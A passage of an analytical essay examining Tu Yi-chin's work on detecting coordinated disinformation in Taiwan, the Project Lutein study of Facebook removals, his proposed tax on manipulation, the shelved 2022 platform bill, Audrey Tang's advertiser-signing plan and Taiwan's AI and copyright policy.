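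But the lab's own election report shows how easily the argument can go wrong. On 2 January 2024, legislators from the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, held a press conference about DPP members who owned shares in a Taiwanese vaccine maker. Troll groups on PTT took up the story and Chinese state media followed on 3 January, so Beijing's media were echoing a Taiwanese dispute. The lab also reported that comments from the two main Facebook groups it studied were 42.6% and 37.2% similar to Chinese state media, but it gave no figure for ordinary opposition voters, who were also complaining about DPP corruption and egg shortages.

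Other groups clearly weren't helping Beijing. The Facebook group that shared the most links, with 575 accounts, mainly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. Chung (2023) reported that the most active group on YouTube in the second week of December either supported the DPP or attacked its opponents. On the other platforms, troll accounts attacked the DPP more than the KMT (on Facebook, for instance, in 14% of comments versus 3.1%). That fits Chinese interests, but the governing party usually gets more criticism from its own citizens too.

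The lab's descriptions of a single event can also conflict. Days before the vote, Taiwan's defence ministry sent an alert about a Chinese satellite launch to phones nationwide, and the English text wrongly called the satellite a missile. Taipei Times reported that Tu told a forum coordinated accounts mainly criticised the government afterwards. But according to the lab's English report, the fake accounts were promoting the government. The two statements may concern different accounts, or one may be a translation error.

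It is difficult to attribute accounts by theme because foreign campaigns borrow local grievances. Eric Hsu of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence, said in TaiwanPlus' *How Authoritarian Countries Target Democracies Like Taiwan Online* that such campaigns use half-truths about existing domestic conflicts to set people against each other. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Fabricating the Facts* similarly finds that disinformation in Taiwan has more to do with political and social tensions than with new technology. An account's complaints about the government therefore don't show whether it is Chinese or Taiwanese.

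Platforms have better clues than an outside lab because they can see the internet addresses that accounts use. Taipei Times noted that some accounts in the networks Facebook and Twitter removed in 2019 had operated from addresses inside China that bypassed the usual block on those sites. But Tech Policy Press' *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing With AI* criticizes platforms and AI companies for mostly reporting who did what and then blocking them, without examining how the accounts work together. Platform data and analysis of how accounts coordinate would be stronger in combination.

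Independent researchers have found coordinated accounts by combining several clues. NDI's *New Variants of COVID-19 disinformation in Taiwan* describes more than 700 fake Facebook accounts that posted harmless material until they all began spreading Chinese vaccine propaganda in 2021. Graphika's *Trolling Taiwan* examines videos that urged Tsai and her commanders to surrender. Graphika's analysts rejected the theory that real users had simply found and shared the videos, because the posts had identical wording and synchronised timing, and some of the accounts looked inauthentic. One YouTube channel had uploaded 22 copies of different versions.

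The latest such investigation came just before Taiwan's local elections in November 2026. SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026) reports that the BBC and The Reporter, a Taiwanese outlet, traced more than 500 AI-faked videos to a Chinese network. Clues such as simplified Chinese characters and activity during office hours pointed to a Chinese company. Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, which removed all of them.

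By contrast, Tu's lab judged another campaign in the same elections to be highly local, finding no involvement by Chinese state media and few posts from abroad. An anonymous source called "Blue Sky" had hinted at sex scandals involving DPP politicians, including the candidate Puma Shen (沈伯洋), who had made his name studying Chinese disinformation. About 90% of the posts appeared in the last 72 hours before the vote. The lab identified 641 coordinated accounts that posted little themselves but commented heavily on Facebook. They also encouraged people to ask Meta's AI assistant about the rumours, apparently to get around moderation. The lab published its findings with the German Institute Taipei in December, and SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026) summarises them.

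This finding makes the lab more credible because it shows that the lab doesn't automatically blame China for coordinated activity. By contrast, SETN reported that the DPP's China department included coordinated accounts and AI videos in its list of foreign interference in the elections. The media scholar Tu Sheng-tsung (杜聖聰) warned in Newtalk (2026) against inferring from the BBC's investigation that "Blue Sky" was foreign. Still, the lab's evidence doesn't rule out foreign money, because an operator abroad can hide behind a Taiwanese internet address or hire a Taiwanese firm.

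The government's totals don't resolve such cases either. The National Security Bureau recorded 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 in 2024, according to the Taipei Times. It also collected more than 2.5 million disputed messages in the first nine months of 2026, nearly 70% of them on Facebook, SETN reported. The problem appears large and growing, though some of the growth may be due to the bureau looking harder.

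### AI-written trolls

On Taiwan Frontlines, Tu said troll accounts used to be easy to recognise because they had no profile or picture. Since generative AI arrived, he said, they have had both, along with a history of posts, and can answer people who write to them. Ordinary users now find them harder to spot, according to Tu, but AI can still recognise them by following their activity.

There is good reason to expect this, because even if AI rewords every message, the accounts still have to gather where the audience is. But their operators can also vary the hours and topics, and spread the work over more accounts so that each pair appears together less often. That would lower the phi coefficient and make the campaign harder to find. Running the campaign would also cost more, although AI reduces that cost too.

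Tu can count only the accounts his lab catches, so he can't tell from them how many it misses. A fair test would mix known fake accounts with verified real ones, then measure how many of each the system flags. Such a test is becoming more important. In October 2026, Taiwanese security officials said China was using systems such as 中科天璣 to mass-produce fake personas and tailor messages to individuals, according to SETN.

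The fact-checking group FactLink found that an influence operation had used generative AI against people campaigning to recall a group of KMT legislators in Taiwan's 2025 votes. Its members described the operation in TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan’s Democracy* and considered it harder to debunk than ordinary disinformation. However, Li (2025), in *An Analysis of False Information Surrounding the Taiwanese “Great Recall” Vote*, found that most false claims in the month before the vote were about election procedure. Fact-checkers can correct these claims regardless of who posted them. Tu's focus on behaviour is more useful for insults and emotional videos, which may contain nothing to check.

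### Do online campaigns warn of an attack?

Tu's boldest claim is that online campaigns precede military action and can give warning of it. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's account of the first 2022 interview, he said that Russian state media began a propaganda campaign a few weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. He said inconspicuous accounts amplified it, and thousands of others passed on whatever those accounts posted. Ukraine's supporters were less organised and mostly shared jokes and pictures from well-known people. He later told The Washington Times that his lab's systems could help Taiwan forecast a Chinese invasion. On Taiwan Frontlines, he cited the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 as a second example of military action preceded by an online campaign.

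The Ukrainian example is plausible, since a government planning a war has reason to prepare public opinion, but the length of the warning is unclear. The programme notes to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *國立教育廣播電臺【新聞真假掰】專訪國立臺北大學犯罪學研究所助理教授沈伯洋Part1* (2022), an interview with Shen, date Russian information and hacking attacks on 42 countries to five months before the invasion, rather than a few weeks.

The Hamas example is weaker. Tu described videos, many in Mandarin, that accused the United States of bringing Israel back to Gaza to commit genocide. He didn't say when they appeared, and the accusation fits the war that followed Hamas's surprise attack at least as well as the period before it. It's also hard to see why Hamas would prepare Mandarin speakers for a surprise attack.

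Both examples also work backwards from an attack. To use campaigns as a warning, people need to know how often one appears and no attack follows. Tu told the Columbia panel that troll activity had peaked when Tsai visited the United States in April 2023 and when President Biden said America would defend Taiwan, but China didn't invade either time. If 19 such peaks pass without an attack for every one that precedes an attack, then a new peak means an attack only one time in 20, even if a peak precedes every attack.

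Campaigns do accompany some Chinese military activity. Taipei Times reported that the US Department of Defense found China had timed official posts and posts from fake Taiwanese accounts to coincide with exercises around the island in May and October 2024. The posts exaggerated the strength of China's forces and spread doubts about American and Japanese help. But these were drills, and Taiwan's armed forces could see the ships and aircraft. To show that Infodemic adds anything to direct observation, Tu would need to publish its warnings in advance and count the false alarms.

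## What does he want done, and how do his views figure in Taiwan's policy debate?

Tu believes that platforms such as Facebook profit from manipulation and tell outsiders too little about how they work, and most of his proposals follow from this. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's August 2022 transcript, he accepted that platforms have to rank posts and remove some, but he wanted third parties to be able to test whether they do it fairly. He thought this mattered especially for Taiwan because Taiwanese people are a minority among Chinese speakers, so their interests suffer if a platform lets just anyone who reads Chinese moderate Chinese-language posts.

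He also opposed deleting suspect accounts. He preferred to make their owners verify themselves again, through a simple check that they are human, which would collect no personal details. An ordinary user whom the software flags by mistake could then keep the account after a few minutes' check. But a hired poster who runs many accounts can pass the check for each one. To prevent that, a platform needs to know whether two accounts have different owners, which is hard to establish while both stay anonymous.

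Tu wanted labels on paid content, and compared hidden promotion to product placement in a news bulletin. But labels work best with honest sponsors, because a firm that uses a hundred accounts to fake public opinion has no reason to label them.

In the Taiwan FactCheck Center's 2023 transcript, he added that the law should ensure that journalists and other creators earn money from their work, an idea campaigners in Taiwan call "news has value" (新聞有價). He said someone can repackage their work as a false story and earn far more than a serious news outlet does. Tu didn't specify who should pay or who would count as a news producer. Making platforms pay can backfire. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to do this, Meta blocked news on Facebook there.

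### Project Lutein

In 2021, Tu's lab began using Project Lutein (葉黃素計畫) to collect evidence about Facebook's removals. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that alerted them to any of their posts that Facebook might have censored. According to the lab's description on Extpose's *Social Media Censorship Research Tool*, censored public posts were added to a public dataset. Tu said many volunteers hadn't known their posts were gone.

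In Taiwan FactCheck Center's account of the first 2022 interview, the lab judged that 98% of the removed posts were neither disinformation nor hate speech. At the center's forum a year later, Tu said that 98% should not have been removed. That is a much stronger claim, because Facebook also bans spam, nudity, threats and fraud, and a post can break those rules without being false or hateful.

Tu also reported that 35% of the removed posts criticised China and 23% were positive about Taiwan. Many were about Taiwan's success against COVID-19, the Hong Kong protests or security problems at Huawei. He concluded that Facebook's moderation was biased, but the percentages can't show that, because they depend on what the volunteers were writing about. If the volunteers wrote 1,000 posts criticising China and 100 praising it, and Facebook removed 2% of each, the lab would receive 20 critical posts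 and two favourable ones, even though Facebook had treated both kinds alike. The volunteers were also likely to expect censorship, since they had installed a plug-in to detect it.

The lab also judged the posts itself, which is a weakness because it had its own views about Facebook. A fairer test would mix removed posts with similar ones that stayed up and have several outside judges assess them without knowing which were which.

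Tu had personal reasons for his suspicion. Facebook rejected one of his appeals immediately, which made him doubt that anyone had reviewed it carefully. An article reposted by the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation reports that Facebook also restricted his account for 30 days after he shared a piece about its moderation with the comment "Welcome to Project Lutein". He still accepted that the company might be innocent, and that bias might come from how it staffed its review teams to save money. He wanted to know where the reviewers for Taiwan worked and what their backgrounds were. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* partly answers this by citing a Facebook policy manager who said that most reviewers of Mandarin posts were in Singapore.

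He repeated the complaint about pandemic posts in Radio Free Asia's *Facebook's Zuckerberg oversaw censorship tool for China* (2025), after a former employee accused the company of building censorship tools with Chinese officials. The following month, Simon Milner, a Meta vice president, told journalists that Facebook had never censored Taiwanese users at Beijing's request and that its system targets posts that many users report, according to Taipei Times. If so, people could get a post taken down by organising to report it, without any order from Beijing or prejudice among reviewers. Project Lutein can't distinguish between these explanations. Facebook could help researchers do so by giving them a random sample of its decisions with the reasons for them, so the project is most useful as an argument for the disclosure Tu wants.

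### A carbon tax for manipulation

By 2026 Tu wanted more than disclosure. He argued for a tax in an episode of the German Marshall Fund podcast *Taiwan Frontlines* (2026), which the podcast's feed dates to 1 March 2026. He had been talking about spotting campaigns in real time and teaching people to recognise them, as they learn to recognise scams. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator who co-hosts the programme, then mentioned the European Union's platform laws and said that Tu sounded like someone who favoured regulating some sort of information. Hsu pressed him to explain how to address the problem, not just why it had happened.

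Tu replied that he supported regulation like the EU's, and compared manipulation to carbon dioxide. He said platforms should remove as much of it as possible, and governments should tax those that don't. He argued on Taiwan Frontlines that fake accounts generate traffic and therefore revenue, while other people bear the cost. He cited a recent study that found Facebook was profiting from fraudulent advertising. He said the Taiwanese government also pays, because when there is more manipulation, it has to buy more advertising to tell people what is really happening.

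The comparison has some appeal because a tax would give platforms a reason to look for fake accounts and let them choose how. They also have login records that outsiders don't. But Tu gave no rate or unit, and the unit would be hard to choose. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A government taxing manipulation would have to decide whether to count accounts, comments, views or revenue, and a campaign that is large by one measure can be small by another.

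His lab's focus on behaviour offers a way to count coordinated posts without judging whether they are true. The danger to speech remains, because detectors make mistakes. For example, a platform might have 10 million comments, 2% of them from coordinated accounts. A detector that finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 160,000 coordinated comments and 98,000 genuine ones, so 38% of the flagged comments would come from ordinary people. If the tax depends on the number of flagged comments, the platform can reduce its bill by deleting all of them, including the genuine ones.

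A narrower tax on money from advertisements and paid boosts that turn out to be fraudulent would be easier to run, because payments leave records. It would cover Tu's example of fraudulent advertising but miss the unpaid comments that his lab mostly studies. Neither version would do much about political polarisation or the design of commercial social media. Florian Schneider of Leiden University, who interviewed fact-checkers, policymakers and digital literacy specialists in Taiwan, found that both were making the problem worse.

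### Who decides what is trustworthy?

On the same podcast, Tu said that trustworthy information should be amplified, because people become confused when false stories spread faster. This is hard to reconcile with his principle of equality of voice, since someone has to choose what to amplify, and what they choose will be heard more than the rest.

He described what he wanted to amplify both as "the real humans' statements" and as the truth. Amplifying real people is compatible with his principle. If fake accounts have drowned them out, reducing the fakes restores the balance without anyone having to rule on who is right. Amplifying the truth requires judging what is true, a job Tu himself had warned in 2022 against giving to AI. His remark about government advertising suggests he was partly thinking of official information. Governments are often right about vaccines or voting procedures,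 but they are also a party to many of the arguments online.

PTT's approach, which Tu had described to Huang, is better. Researchers can give users and moderators tools for spotting coordination, and the moderators, whom users elect and can remove, decide what to do. Tu said then that it was not for him to set the rules. Facebook's users can't elect or remove moderators, which may be why he turned to the state.

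### The 2022 bill and the free-speech objection

Taiwan had already tried to follow the EU. On 29 June 2022, the National Communications Commission (NCC), the media regulator, published a draft Digital Intermediary Services Act. 陳 (2024), a law thesis at National Taiwan University, describes the draft as drawing heavily on the EU's Digital Services Act. The draft covered fraud, deepfakes and revenge porn as well as disinformation. It would have let authorities seek court orders restricting content, and have platforms attach warnings to posts.

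Internet-freedom advocates were split over the bill, according to Hioe, but the public response was overwhelmingly hostile. By the evening of 19 August, nearly 20,000 people had registered opposition on the government's consultation site, and 91 had registered support. The founder of Bahamut, a Taiwanese gaming forum, warned that a platform unable to tell whether a post was illegal would have to delete it. Yu reports in *Digital Intermediary Services Act draft put on hold* that the NCC put the draft on hold that day. In September its spokesman said the commission was "back to square one" and had no timeline for another attempt, according to ECCT's *No new timetable for internet content bill* (2022).

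Liao Yuan-hao, a law professor at National Chengchi University, explained the objection in comments to the public broadcaster PTS. He said Taiwanese people are used to free speech, and when a government takes the power to label posts and request their removal, everyone will wonder whether they can still criticise anything.

Tu answered this kind of objection in an interview that aired twelve days before the NCC shelved the bill, though he was talking about PTT. He conceded that every control restricts free expression to some extent. He said controls should aim to restrict only speech that someone has bought or has amplified by improper means, and 吳 and 陳 quote him as saying that this is hard to treat as a matter of "0 or 1". In 2024 he told Glenn and Sheives that platforms that claim to defend free speech but won't explain their algorithms are really protecting a right to manipulate.

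The reply works well for bought accounts, since a client who loses them can still speak under his own name, but less well for volunteers. Members of a party or a fan club may agree in a private chat to comment on the same posts, each from one account and unpaid. They would fit the lab's description of coordinated behaviour, and a law would have to specify whether their methods were improper. It would also have to protect activists who hide their names for good reason.

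On the podcast, Tu said Taiwan struggles to regulate platforms because big technology companies "just don't bother" with its rules. That may explain weak enforcement, but not the failure of the 2022 bill, which Taiwanese users and forums did much to stop. A tax on manipulation would probably meet the same opposition.

### Audrey Tang's alternative

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, took a different approach. In a 2024 conversation with Stanford researchers, published by the transcript archive SayIt, Tang said the ministry would regulate advertisers and leave general speech alone. Anyone who paid to promote a post, even an individual, would have to sign with a digital certificate from the government or an authority it approved. That would make it much harder to advertise under a celebrity's name or to pose as a thousand people. PTT and Wikipedia would be exempt because they don't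 sell promotion. In July 2024, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included duties for advertising platforms.

Tang's plan is closer to Tu's original principle than Tu's own tax is. It deals with money and false identity and doesn't require anyone to measure manipulation. But it covers less. One of the researchers pointed out that a signature identifies the influencer who promotes a post, not the client who pays the influencer. Tang answered that it would at least give investigators leads to pursue under other laws, such as the Anti-Infiltration Act.

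Tang's main worry was the loss of anonymity, especially for whistleblowers. The ministry was working on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are unique individuals without revealing who they are. If the method works on a large scale, it could fill the gap in Tu's proposal to verify accounts, because one hired poster could no longer pass as many people.

Tu and Tang sound most alike on AI itself. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang called for open checks and AI whose actions outsiders can verify, and preferred models trained for a specific purpose because they are easier to check. Tu also favours specialised models, mostly because he thinks Taiwan is good at making them. Tang would also move computing power away from poorly understood forms of AI because of the risk of irreversible damage, which Tu rarely discusses.

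### AI law, data and chips

Taiwan promulgated an Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Deputy Minister of Digital Affairs Isabel Hou Attends Privacy Symposium*. The government's earlier draft contained principles similar to Tu's, including privacy, transparency, explainability and accountability. But the legal scholar Liu Ching-yi (劉靜怡) noted in a May 2025 lecture that its drafters drew on international documents such as the OECD's AI recommendation and the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI. She criticised the draft's rights provisions, and their counterparts in Japan and South Korea, for having no concrete effect. The draft also relied on existing laws for penalties, a much milder approach than taxing platforms.

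Tu told Huang in 2023 that Taiwan was starting to consider how to revise its personal data law for AI, and he cited the GDPR as a model. Liu observed that the draft AI act left Taiwan's personal data law in force. By April 2026, the digital ministry was drafting another bill, to help government agencies share data with privacy protection designed in from the start. Tu might welcome the protection, but sharing data between agencies often means secondary use, which he has warned against.

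His views on paying for content are directly relevant to sovereign AI, meaning models and training data that a country controls. The digital ministry set up a corpus of Taiwanese texts for this purpose in late 2025. By October 2026 it held 7,161 items, only 111 of them from private sources, according to BusinessNext's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難* (2026). The minister, Lin Yi-jing (林宜敬), had asked publishers to license their work for free, and few responded.

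Copyright law is another obstacle. Training a model involves copying texts, and Taiwan's fair use rules don't mention training. In July 2025, the Central News Agency filed a criminal complaint against a doctoral student whose free dataset included 140,000 of its articles. The two sides settled and the student withdrew the dataset. Some lawyers and developers now want an exemption for AI training, as in Japan and the EU. Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信), who teaches intellectual property law, disagrees. In the article on the corpus, which BusinessNext republished from Business Today (今周刊), he argues that the law needs no amendment and developers should simply pay.

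Tu's principle puts him closer to Chang. It also suits his business, since FedGPT relies partly on licensed data. A broad exemption would let competitors use for free some of the data the lab pays for, though it would save the lab money too.

In her lecture, Liu set out wider objections to sovereign AI. Critics fear that a government could build its own slant into a national model, and they doubt that any one country can develop such AI alone. Liu thought that proper rules, from collecting data to using the model, could reduce the risk of slant. She also treated American export controls as a newer form of the same technological nationalism, one that denies technology to other countries.

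Tu is lukewarm about those controls. He told Taiwan Frontlines that they help in the short term but are bad for the United States in the long run. A Chinese company can rent computers abroad to train a language model, he argued, but every drone and self-driving vehicle needs its own chips, so controls can slow their production. China is developing substitutes, which he put a couple of generations behind. He is right about renting as long as the law permits it, but his argument about drones is weaker, because the toughest American controls apply to powerful data-centre chips and many drones can run on much simpler ones.

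### How much influence does he have?

Tu has access to people in power. He holds the board seats and advisory posts listed in his official biography, and his lab has worked with the central government and major hospitals. Tang told the Stanford researchers that the lab and Infodemic were among the groups whose work showed that foreign campaigns now often inflame hatred without using false claims. In 2023, the DPP invited Tu to brief its Central Standing Committee on detecting manipulation. Lai Ching-te, then party chairman and now president, said that Tu had identified a serious problem for the party and for Taiwan, and that a solution already existed. Lai's other published remarks that day were about student loans and university fees.

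None of this shows that Tu changed a law. Labelled advertising, auditable AI and control over one's own data all had other supporters, in Taiwan and abroad, and neither the AI Basic Act nor the anti-fraud law includes his most distinctive proposal, the tax. Others also reached similar conclusions on sovereign AI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *International AI Expert Exchange* lists five experts at an October 2025 symposium. Tu was not among them, but two recommended adapting open-source models to Taiwan, as the public TAIDE project does. His influence is easier to document in the tools that hospitals and officials use than in legislation.

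The DPP briefing also complicates the lab's position, because within a year the lab was reporting that coordinated accounts attacked the DPP more than its main rival. The briefing doesn't prove bias, and the lab reported on accounts that favoured the DPP too, but opposition voters have a fair reason to want someone else to check the results.

A tax would make this more pressing, because someone would have to count the fake accounts. Tu told Glenn and Sheives that government agencies should not be the main evaluators and should rely on civil society groups. That would make it harder for a ruling party to abuse the system. But his own lab would be an obvious candidate for the work, and it would then need the kind of outside checks he wants for Facebook.
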